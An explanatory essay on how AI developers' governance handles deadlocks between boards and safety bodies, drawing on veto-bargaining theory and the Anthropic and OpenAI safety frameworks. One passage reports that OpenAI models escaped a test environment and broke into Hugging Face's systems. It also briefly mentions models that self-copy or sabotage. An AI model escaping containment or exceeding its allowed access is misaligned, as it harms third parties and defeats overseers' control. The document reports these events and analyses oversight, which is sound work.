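# Default Outcomes When Approving Bodies Deadlock over AI Safety Policy

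## Why a disagreement still leaves some rule in force

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Some developers give more than one body a say over the framework, such as the board of directors and a separate safety committee or trust. An approving body is one whose consent the developer needs before changing the framework or making certain decisions under it. When two approving bodies disagree, some rule, called the default outcome, still governs what the company's staff may do.

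In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model that can run machine-learning experiments for days without a person's help. The framework has rules for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but none for a model that does the developer's own research. The board drafts a rule that lets staff use the model at once while a monitoring team reads a sample of its work every week. The safety body drafts a rule that bars anyone from using the model until outside testers have spent two months with it. Each body votes down the other's draft. The next morning, an engineer wants to start a job on the model. She will either be allowed to or not, so some rule is in effect even though the two bodies agreed on none.

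The two bodies have not decided anything, but one of those two answers now applies. If the framework lets staff use any model it does not restrict, she can go ahead, which is most of what the board wanted. If it forbids using a new model without the consent of both bodies, she has to wait, which is most of what the safety body wanted. The votes are the same in both cases, so the result depends on a sentence written earlier, quite possibly without a case like this in mind.

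*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. In Greece, only the parliament has to agree to a change in the law, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the President must all agree, unless two-thirds majorities in Congress override the President. A board and a safety body that must both consent are two veto players, and they are in deadlock when no proposal has the consent of both.

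The literature on veto bargaining calls the default outcome the reversion point, or reversion policy. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out a basic model in which one side proposes a change to the existing or reversion policy and the other side accepts or vetoes it. A veto that nobody overrides leaves the reversion policy in effect. The paper's examples include presidents and legislatures, a board that puts a budget to the voters, and a subordinate who brings a superior an alternative to current policy.

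One of their results is that vetoes never happen if each side knows exactly what the other will accept, because the side that writes the offer (the proposer) won't make one that is bound to fail. A company's safety body that has never refused a draft may therefore have had no influence, or it may have shaped every draft before it arrived. Deadlock can also exist without a recorded vote.

When nobody agrees, the old policy usually carries on. Tsebelis (2002) uses the term "status quo" almost throughout *Veto Players*, but he concedes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be more accurate. He reports that in eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, parliaments' final vote was between the bill and the status quo for 73 percent of 541 bills. For the rest, a rule or a vote in parliament determined the alternative to the bill.

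Budgets are a familiar exception to the rule that a failure to agree leaves the existing arrangement in place. Miller (2000) points out in *Veto Games* that without a new appropriations bill there is no new money, so the default is likely to be extreme, with less spending than any of the players would like. Britain's departure from the European Union is another exception. Callander and Martin (2025) note in *Policy Decay and Political Competition* that once the government had given formal notice, Britain would leave without a deal two years later unless Parliament approved one. A failure to agree would not have preserved Britain's membership.

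Game theorists long assumed that failure to agree is worse for everyone than any agreement. Their standard example was two people dividing a cake, who get no cake until they agree. Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, object that this assumption suits dividing money better than making policy, where some participants are probably content with things as they are. An AI developer can choose what happens when its approvers fail to agree. Its framework can keep the old rules in force until new ones replace them, let them lapse on a set date, or require work to stop.

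### A scale of strictness

A numerical example makes it easier to see how much the default matters. Strictness runs from 0, where staff may do anything they like with a model, to 10, where they may not work on it at all. The board's ideal rule is at 3 and the safety body's is at 7. Each prefers whichever rule is closer to its ideal, regardless of whether that rule is too strict or too lax. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2017) uses the same one-dimensional model for executives and legislatures.

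Suppose the default is 5, the board prefers 3, and the safety body prefers 7. A move to 4 would please the board but leave the safety body three units from its preferred point instead of two, so the safety body would refuse. The board would refuse a move to 6 for the same reason. A move to 2 or 8 would be even worse for one of them. Any change from 5 moves the policy further from one body's preferred point, so the default stays in force however the proposal is drafted.

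Suppose the default is 1. The board's preferred rule is two units away, and it prefers anything between 1 and 5 to the default. The safety body's preferred rule is six units away, and it prefers anything stricter than 1. Both would therefore prefer any rule between 1 and 5 to the default. If the default were 9, both would prefer any rule between 5 and 9.

In general, let the default be *q*. If *q* is between 3 and 7, the board prefers only rules between 6 − *q* and *q*, which are laxer than the default, while the safety body prefers only stricter rules, so there is no rule that both prefer to the default. If *q* is below 3, both bodies prefer every rule between *q* and 6 − *q* to the default. If *q* is above 7, both prefer every rule between 14 − *q* and *q*.

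The gridlock range runs from 3 to 7, inclusive. A default in this range cannot change because any move would make at least one veto player worse off. Economists call this range the Pareto set, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) defines it in nearly those words.

More time does not help, at least in theory. In Banks and Duggan's model, participants can bargain for any number of rounds, and a randomly chosen member makes the offer in each. When everyone must consent and the default already lies in the gridlock range, the default is the only possible outcome, either because the talks never end or because someone proposes it and the others accept. Shifting such a default requires persuading a body to change its position, changing what it gets in return, or changing the consent rule.

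When the default lies outside the range, agreement is possible but not certain. In the invented case, the framework has no rule for a model that does research, so the default is close to 0. Both bodies would gain from some rule in the low single figures. They can still end up with none, because a veto player may reject an offer it prefers to the default in the hope of a better one next time, as Miller describes presidents doing. Two rejected drafts are therefore poor evidence that no compromise exists.

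The scale simplifies a good deal. It gives a board one preferred point, although a board is several people. If the board votes by simple majority, its median director's preferred point can stand for the whole. Adding an approving body makes change harder only if it increases the distance between the outermost bodies. A third body whose preferred point is 5 has no effect on the range, because it will also accept any change that the other two accept. Tsebelis says that the two outer players have "absorbed" it. A developer that adds a moderate committee to a board and a strict trust therefore hasn't made its framework harder to change. A third body at 9, however, stretches the range to run from 3 to 9.

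Placing preferences on a single line is a more serious simplification. Ganghof observes that even a large number of veto players could easily agree if they cared about different things. A board that cares mostly about release dates and a safety body that cares mostly about the theft of model weights might trade concessions on the two issues, ending a deadlock that looks permanent on a single line. He also warns that researchers usually have to infer what the players want from the behaviour they are trying to explain. The 3 and the 7 are assumed values that nobody could find in a real company's documents.

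Evidence from the United States Congress that the gridlock range matters in practice is mixed. Keith Krehbiel's Pivotal Politics model of American lawmaking predicts fewer laws when the range is wide, but earlier tests gave that prediction little support. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, divided major laws into ideological and non-ideological ones. A wider range was associated with fewer ideological laws, as the model predicts, but with more non-ideological ones. Congress is very different from a company's boardroom, but the finding suggests that the idea fits disagreements about how much risk to accept and is a poor guide to whether two bodies will fix a test that both think is broken.

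Gridlock is not bad in itself. An observer should welcome a policy being hard to change only if she likes the policy, which Tsebelis calls a tautology that people ignore surprisingly often. If 5 is a sensible level of strictness, a deadlock that preserves it does no harm.

### Changing the policy and approving a model

The engineer's problem involves two disputes that are easy to confuse. The board and the safety body disagree about what the framework should require of every model that can do research. They may also disagree about whether this particular model can go ahead under whichever version of the framework is in force.

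A deadlock can leave a model free to run or hold it back, depending on whether the bodies disagree about the framework's text or about approving the model. If they cannot agree on new text, the old text normally remains in force, and it imposes no limit on abilities it has no rule for. If they cannot agree to approve a model, and the framework requires their approval, the model stays at its current stage.

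Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an approval rule. Its framework provides for risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the framework by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve going ahead when the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. The Trust is an outside body that elects members of the board. Requiring both bodies to approve going ahead does not necessarily mean that both must consent to a change in the framework's wording. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, covers risk reports and governance in separate sections.

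A safety body with only one of these powers is weaker than it may appear. If it can refuse models but has no say over the framework's text, the board can rewrite the framework so that those models no longer need approval. If it has a say only over the text, it cannot stop a model that satisfies the existing rules, even if it wants new ones. Decisions about models are also closer to yes-or-no than decisions about text, although conditions such as internal use only or constant monitoring allow outcomes in between.

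### When the text stays and its effect changes

Drift is a change in a policy's effects when the models or risks change but its text does not. For example, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities with less compute. The term comes from research on American social policy, where a minimum wage not linked to inflation loses value as prices rise. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, conclude that "authoritative inaction does not preserve the status quo".

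Drift complicates the scale because a rule's position depends on its effect on the current model. Suppose a rule that worked like a 5 for last year's models works like a 4 for this year's. It is still inside the gridlock range, so it stays in force, but the board is now a point closer to what it wants without having acted, and the safety body is further away. If the same rule works like a 2, it has left the range, and both bodies prefer anything between 2 and 4 to it.

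Callander and Martin note that in most models of drift, lawmakers act only once events have pushed a policy outside the range. Their paper instead studies what they call decay, in which a policy works worse for everybody as it ages. A test that no longer detects the ability it was designed for would be an example. Decay gives both sides a reason to bargain even when the policy's strictness is inside the range, though it also lets each side refuse a fix until it gets concessions.

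### Four answers

A developer can decide in advance what happens when its approving bodies disagree, and it has four main options. A final-word rule lets one body decide, so no deadlock arises. A second option keeps the old policy in force until the bodies agree on a new one. A pause default stops specified training, internal use or release until they agree. A stricter-of-two rule applies the more demanding of the two proposals in the meantime.

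The default determines when the engineer can start her job and whether anyone has to check the work. If the board has the final word, she starts at once and a monitoring team samples the work. If the old policy stays and does not make her wait for approval, she starts at once and nobody has to check the work, which is laxer than even the board proposed. If a pause covers internal use, she waits until the two bodies settle their disagreement. If the stricter of the two drafts applies, she waits only the two months that the outside testers need.

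## The case for giving one body the final word, as developers now do

Under a final-word rule, the engineer gets her answer the same day. If the board has the final word, its draft becomes the policy as soon as the directors vote for it. The policy moves to 3 on the strictness scale whether it was at 0, 5 or 9 before, because the board doesn't need the safety body's consent to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a version of this rule for changes to their safety frameworks. Both also give a second body some power over decisions about models, and it is much less clear what happens if the bodies disagree about those decisions.

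### How Anthropic changes its policy

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as current when it last updated its policy page on December 2.

The board must consult the Trust but can adopt a draft over its objection, so the Trust has no veto. The Trust cannot start an amendment either, since the clause gives that task to the two executives. Trustees who think the policy is too lax about models that do research can still raise the issue at the regular briefings the company must give them.

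The clause still leaves room for a deadlock between the executives and the board. Directors who want a stricter rule have nothing to approve until the executives send them a draft, and if the directors reject that draft, the old text stays. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a company's board selects and oversees its leaders, especially the chief executive. A chief executive who refused to send the directors a draft they had asked for would risk being removed.

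The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions about models without needing approval from the board or the Trust. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk report is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it, and they tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

The Trust has more power over who checks the company's work. When Anthropic chooses outside experts to review a risk report, it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval, which reverses their roles in the amendment clause. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review. These powers could matter a good deal in a dispute about facts, but they are in the same document, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust.

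### The one decision that needs both

The two executives can approve a risk report alone unless the argument from marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", in which case the board and the Trust must both approve it. The extra approval makes sense because almost any developer can make that argument by pointing to a rival that is at least as dangerous.

Anthropic's policy has no provision for the case where the board approves the report and the Trust refuses. It sets no deadline for the Trust's answer, provides for no second vote or mediator, and has no rule for the model in the meantime. The natural reading is that the company is not allowed to proceed, which would make the clause a small default in favor of pausing.

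The timing of risk reports is a problem for that reading. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, and each one covers all the models the public is already using. If the Trust refuses to approve a report on a model that customers have had for a month, the policy doesn't specify whether the company must withdraw the model, hold back the next one, or only rewrite the report.

Joint approval is even harder to apply to internal use. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model. Read literally, the joint-approval clause covers only risk reports, not this shorter document. An engineer could have been running jobs on the model for weeks before either body had anything to approve.

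Someone also has to decide whether marginal risk plays a "major" role. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so an executive who shares in the decision has a large say in whether that decision is final. After a refusal, the executives could rewrite the report to rely less on comparisons with rivals and approve the new version themselves. The board could go further and delete the clause after consulting the Trust. The wording permits both steps, though either would cause a row and the Trust has ways of retaliating.

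### OpenAI's leadership decides, and its board can reverse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit about who has the final word. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

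OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In the United States Senate, a filibuster is a minority's use of prolonged debate to prevent a vote. A body whose consent is required can block a decision by voting no, but it can also postpone its meeting or ask for another study, and Anthropic's joint-approval clause leaves open what happens then. OpenAI's leadership also decides on changes to the framework itself, after the group reviews them and makes a recommendation.

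Under OpenAI's framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the full board can overturn a decision or order leadership to take a different course. If a model needed the board's approval, it could not go ahead until a majority voted yes. Under the current rules, it goes ahead until the directors learn of the decision, meet, and vote by majority to reverse it, so an evenly split board cannot stop it. The power to reverse may be enough for a gradual release to a few customers, but it is of little use once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

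OpenAI has a separate procedure for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose updates. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, "for oversight".

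The procedure is headed "Update and approval process" but does not include an approver. Under this wording, neither the committee nor the Irish board has a vote on updates. OpenAI also has up to 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker rule until a month after it takes effect. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

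### The Safety and Security Committee's approval right

The committee appears to have gained stronger powers since OpenAI wrote the *Preparedness Framework*. In October 2025 the company finished restructuring its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the corporation. The group says the committee has the right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release.

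Those two descriptions imply different defaults. An approval right means a release waits until the committee approves it, while a power to halt means the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. OpenAI has not published the contract language that would show which power the committee has, and Not For Private Gain itself says only that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right.

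Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's questions and data requests had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has some influence, but it is weaker evidence that the committee has a veto. He described requests that met no resistance, so they don't show what would happen if leadership refused one. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made them. The small number of requests proves little either way because, as Cameron and McCarty note, executives who expect an objection can hold a model back without waiting for one.

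OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so a dispute could begin with an argument over that. For example, leadership might regard a large internal research run as ordinary engineering while the committee considered it a safety matter. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent, but that too is unpublished. As of September 2026, the *Preparedness Framework* still dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release, although OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the document.

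### Speed, responsibility and hostages

A body that decides alone can change the rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Two of them revised the threshold for models that automate AI research, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the Trust's consent had been required, each version could have led to a negotiation.

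Some decisions cannot wait for a meeting. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that they did not need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A committee of part-time directors can't share in decisions that arise every few days. But quick decisions by staff did not prevent the attack in this case. A power to reverse decisions is also of little use to directors who hear of them only afterwards, and nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

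A final-word rule also makes it clear who is responsible. When OpenAI's leadership accepts a risk, the chief executive or the person he designated has accepted it. If two bodies deadlock and a model runs without rules in the meantime, neither has voted for that outcome, and each can blame the other.

How much this helps outsiders depends on what the company publishes. OpenAI promises to explain its reasoning for major deployments, and its employees can request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but it does not promise to tell the public when leadership overrules the group. Anthropic records the differences between versions of its policy but has no duty to publish what the Trust said about them. So an outsider may know who made a decision without knowing that anyone warned against it. Publishing the adviser's written opinion would fix much of this problem without giving the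 adviser a veto.

The best argument for giving one body the final word is that it prevents either body from blocking a repair they both want in order to win a concession elsewhere. Suppose a test for hacking ability has stopped working and both bodies want to replace it. If both must consent, the safety body can refuse until the board accepts a stricter rule on something unrelated. The board can do the same with a repair that the safety body wants more. Callander and Martin's work on decay suggests that such repairs are natural sources of leverage, because everyone loses while the policy gets worse. If the board has the final word, it can replace the test without making a concession.

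A repair can be hard to tell from a change in strictness, though. Anthropic's July revision addressed the case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace holds steady or slows. The company decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, reasoning that the trend might well continue without accelerating. That clarification is defensible, but crossing the threshold also makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted risk report, so a narrower definition can delay that review. The change is less worrying because the Trust can still demand a review on its own initiative, although it could not have blocked the new definition.

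### What is left for the second body

One objection is that a safety body without a veto is only an adviser. If the safety body prefers a rule at 7 on the scale and the board prefers one at 3, the rule will be set at 3, as it would be if the safety body preferred 5 or 10. The safety body can affect the result only by changing what the board wants.

A safety body's advice can sometimes change the board's mind, because the safety body may have seen test results that the directors have not. Advice works much less well when the two bodies accept the same facts but disagree about how much risk is tolerable. A developer that sets up a separate safety body because it expects commercial pressure on the board is preparing for this disagreement about risk.

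Advisers also depend on the people they advise. GovAI noted that the risk reports under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still rely largely on self-reporting. The Trust's newer power to demand outside reviews partly addresses that concern. OpenAI's leadership can decline to reappoint an inconvenient member of the Safety Advisory Group after a year. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to helping the Safety and Security Committee oversee the corporation.

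Speed, clear responsibility and freedom from hostage-taking are reasons to have one decider, but they support giving the final word to the safety body just as well as to the board. The rule would then be at 7, and the engineer would wait two months for the outside testers. The separate argument for choosing the board is that its directors answer for the whole company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. A safety body with a narrower task might give too little weight to the drawbacks of delay, though a board whose company is racing its competitors might give them too much.

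### Power over the directors

Defenders of Anthropic's arrangement can reply that the Trust does not need a veto because it chooses most of the people who decide. According to the registration statement, the Trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) put the number at four of seven.

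The Trust's power to elect directors could be strong. Suppose the four directors it elects want a rule at 7 on the scale and the other three want 3. The median director wants 7, so a simple majority adopts 7, and the Trust gets everything it wants without any formal say over the text. If one of the four seats is empty, the board splits three to three and the result depends on who breaks the tie.

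Anthropic was in that position shortly before its public offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reported on October 7 that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. Amodei is also one of the two people who propose changes to the policy. If the Trust's directors and the others had split evenly over an amendment, he could have both proposed it and cast the deciding vote for it.

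The example assumes that directors want what the body that elected them wants, but they may not. Class T directors have the same duty as their colleagues to balance the company's several interests. They do hold positions that matter for safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the Trust fills both their seats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will push very hard, writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the Trust may be closer to 4 than to 7, and the board would rarely have to overrule it.

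Removing a director is also a clumsy way to settle an argument about one clause. The Trust would lose that director's judgement on everything else and have to find a replacement while the disputed rule was already in force. The power probably has most of its effect in advance, by giving directors a reason to take the consultation seriously. That could be enough for an amendment that people argue over for months, but it wouldn't help with a decision about the engineer's job, which starts in the morning.

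Stockholders may also be able to overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that they could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust's design does require a supermajority of stockholders that increases over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

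The public offering gave the founders more power. Under the registration statement, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders receives 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors outside the Trust's seats. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can discipline the board only if it doesn't provoke the founders and employees into uniting against it. Amodei is part of the founders' company, so he would have a say in overruling the Trust, which elects most of the directors who supervise him.

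At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. This power is formally stronger than the Trust's because it covers the whole board. But apart from Kolter, the same people sit on both boards, so a nonprofit board that disciplined the corporation's directors would mostly be disciplining its own members. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and to do so within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain reported that the company had not named one as of September 2026.

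## The case for keeping the old policy in force

If a board and a safety body reject each other's drafts, the simplest default is to keep the existing policy in force. Supporters can point out that it is the last policy both bodies accepted. Either body may have come to regret it, but both approved it under the proper procedure, and neither of the rival drafts has that approval. The argument is weaker at a developer that created its safety body after writing its policy, since the new body never agreed to the text.

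Staff also know the old policy and have built tests, monitoring tools and release plans around it, and other people can check whether they follow it. Anthropic, for instance, lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Such checks are much easier with a settled policy than with a new interim rule.

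If the old policy stays in force after a deadlock, nobody seems at first to gain by stalling, because a body that stalls ends up with what it already had. If deadlock instead triggered a rule that the safety body preferred to the current one, the safety body would have a reason to reject every draft. With the old policy as the default, a board that wants weaker rules has to persuade the safety body to accept them.

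Keeping the old policy in force by default could have delayed Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The new version no longer promised to hold to this regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust had held a veto and opposed the change, the earlier commitment would have stayed in force until the board convinced the Trust.

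Keeping the old policy in force might not have been an improvement. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to it. A veto for the Trust would have made the policy more binding, and so closer to what those readers believed.

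### Why legislatures keep old laws

Most legislatures use the same default. A law stays in force after the majority that passed it has lost an election, and people sign contracts and plan their retirement on that assumption. It also remains clear what the law is while politicians argue about changing it. Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and if it falls short, the existing text applies.

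Keeping the old policy in force by default can protect it from determined opponents. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) found that most American social programs had survived direct attempts to cut them back since the 1970s. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005) discusses Hacker's work and stresses the number of veto points in American government, meaning stages at which somebody can block a bill. The programs were also popular, so the default was not the only reason they survived.

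A company's policy is backed by fewer other rules than a country's statutes are. If no statute mentions a new kind of machine, someone it injures can still sue the maker for negligence, and general law fills many other gaps that legislators leave. An AI developer may have no general internal rule that applies when its safety framework has a gap.

### Three new models and one old text

An old policy can cover a new model well, cover it badly, or have no rule for it. Suppose a developer had copied version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026 and required both a board and a safety body to consent to any change.

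The company's next model gives students more help with known biological weapons than its last one did. The existing policy already covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It calls for filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, controls on who may bypass them, and continual searches for weaknesses. The company is free to exceed these minimum standards. If the bodies deadlock over a redraft of this part, the old standards still cover the new model.

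In another case, a model makes the company's researchers twice as productive. Version 3.0 set the threshold for its most demanding measures at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the pace of progress. In the company's illustration, extra computing power and better algorithms together give a ninefold improvement in a normal year, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller improvement than that.

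Anthropic could fix the unclear sentence within weeks. Two approving bodies may agree that it is unclear but want opposite changes, and the old wording stays in force until they settle on one. In the meantime, whoever interprets the policy for the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The developer then trains a model that can break into computer networks without help. None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one automated research. The developer would still have to publish risk reports, but the policy would require no particular safeguard against hacking before release.

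If a safety framework doesn't restrict an activity, staff are usually free to do it. Their authority to train and run models comes from their employer, and the framework only limits that authority.

Executives can still choose to be careful. Anthropic's April revision confirmed that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. But neither approving body can make the executives pause.

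A policy can also prohibit dangerous models by default, without listing each danger. Anthropic's older commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards was general enough to cover a model that could bring down a power grid, even if nobody had written a threshold for that. Someone still had to judge which models were capable of catastrophic harm, and a board and a safety body could disagree about that too.

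### How quickly the rules date

The changelog at the end of Anthropic's policy suggests that gaps and bad fits are common, which makes them matter more. The policy's threshold for models that automate AI research had five wordings in less than two years.

| Date | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A new threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels instead of one: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
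| February 2026 | A single test: whether a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | A clearer definition, based on the pace of progress and not on researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | An exception for cases where AI tools speed up research but overall progress holds steady or slows |

Fixed tests also became outdated quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required itself to show that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Getting two bodies to approve them would presumably be harder. The same revision dropped a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's full abilities, because specific methods can go out of date.

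Anthropic had also tried to write rules before it needed them. It grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, explaining that its thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The original promise would be more useful to a developer that keeps its old policy during a deadlock, because the next tests would be in place before there was a model to disagree about.

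Anthropic wanted the changes and also wrote the changelog's explanations of them, so the changelog is not neutral evidence. Some revisions narrowed the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its level-three security had to withstand. A year later it changed the threshold for novel weapons from models that could significantly help expert-backed teams to models that can replace a scarce, world-leading specialist. Anthropic considers the new wording a better match for the threat, but a model could cross the old threshold without crossing the new one. A safety body with a veto might reasonably have blocked this change while welcoming better tests.

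The revisions have also become less frequent, and Anthropic made none in almost five months after July 8.

### Winning by refusing to act

If the old rules restrict less and less as models improve, a board that wants fewer limits can get them by rejecting every new draft.

Hacker's main finding was that the American programs that survived direct attack came to cover a smaller share of the risks people faced, partly because employers were cutting back the private benefits on which much of the system relied. He called this process drift. Opponents of a larger welfare state could gradually change what the programs did, without repealing anything, by blocking updates that would have dealt with the new risks.

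One of his examples is the defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s. Private health benefits were reaching fewer people, and reformers wanted the government to make up the difference, but conservatives and affected interest groups blocked them. Researchers who looked only for cuts to existing programs had nothing to record, although the defeat greatly affected who had protection.

A board could do the same with very little effort. If the safety body proposed a rule for research models every quarter, and the board sent it back each time with a request for more evidence, the company would have a year of unmonitored use without any director having voted for it. The minutes would show only that the board was careful about adopting an unproven rule.

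It would be hard to prove that the directors intended this. Hacker accepts that some drift is inadvertent, and he warns against assuming that a policy should expand to meet new risks. The directors may honestly consider the safety body's rule excessive. One useful sign of their intent is whether they offer a rule of their own. In the engineer's case, the board offered weekly samples of the model's work, and the safety body turned down that protection.

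Drift can also favor the stricter side. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. By October 2024 the company had decided that these abilities, at the level it had originally set, did not require such safeguards, and it changed the policy so that reaching the threshold would prompt further testing instead. A safety body with a veto could have kept the old threshold by refusing to discuss it, and each more capable model would have come closer to reaching it. Drift probably favors looser rules more often, though, because a policy's authors can't write specific limits on abilities they haven't thought of.

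Gaps also become harder to close with time. Galvin and Hacker studied drift in labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that it creates new interests and alliances that affect later reform. Something similar could happen inside a developer. After a year with an unrestricted research model, whole teams would depend on it. A two-month wait for outside testers would have been a nuisance at the start, but would interrupt most of their work by then.

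### When an old rule blocks a better safeguard

Old rules can also hold back people who are trying to be more careful. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy. The policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own. Staff had replaced them with tasks the company considered a stronger test, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first. They had also finished a round of testing three days late, and Anthropic said the extra time led to better tests. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

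Both lapses were small, and the company says both improved the results. If staff had followed the stricter reading during a deadlock, they would have had to keep using the weaker tasks until both bodies approved new ones.

The problem is less serious when a rule sets a minimum. A company that must keep its filters at least as robust as last year's can install better ones without asking anyone. Rules that prescribe a method cause more trouble, because staff can comply only by using that method. If the rule requires an outdated test, staff can sometimes run a better one alongside it, but that leaves less time for the better test.

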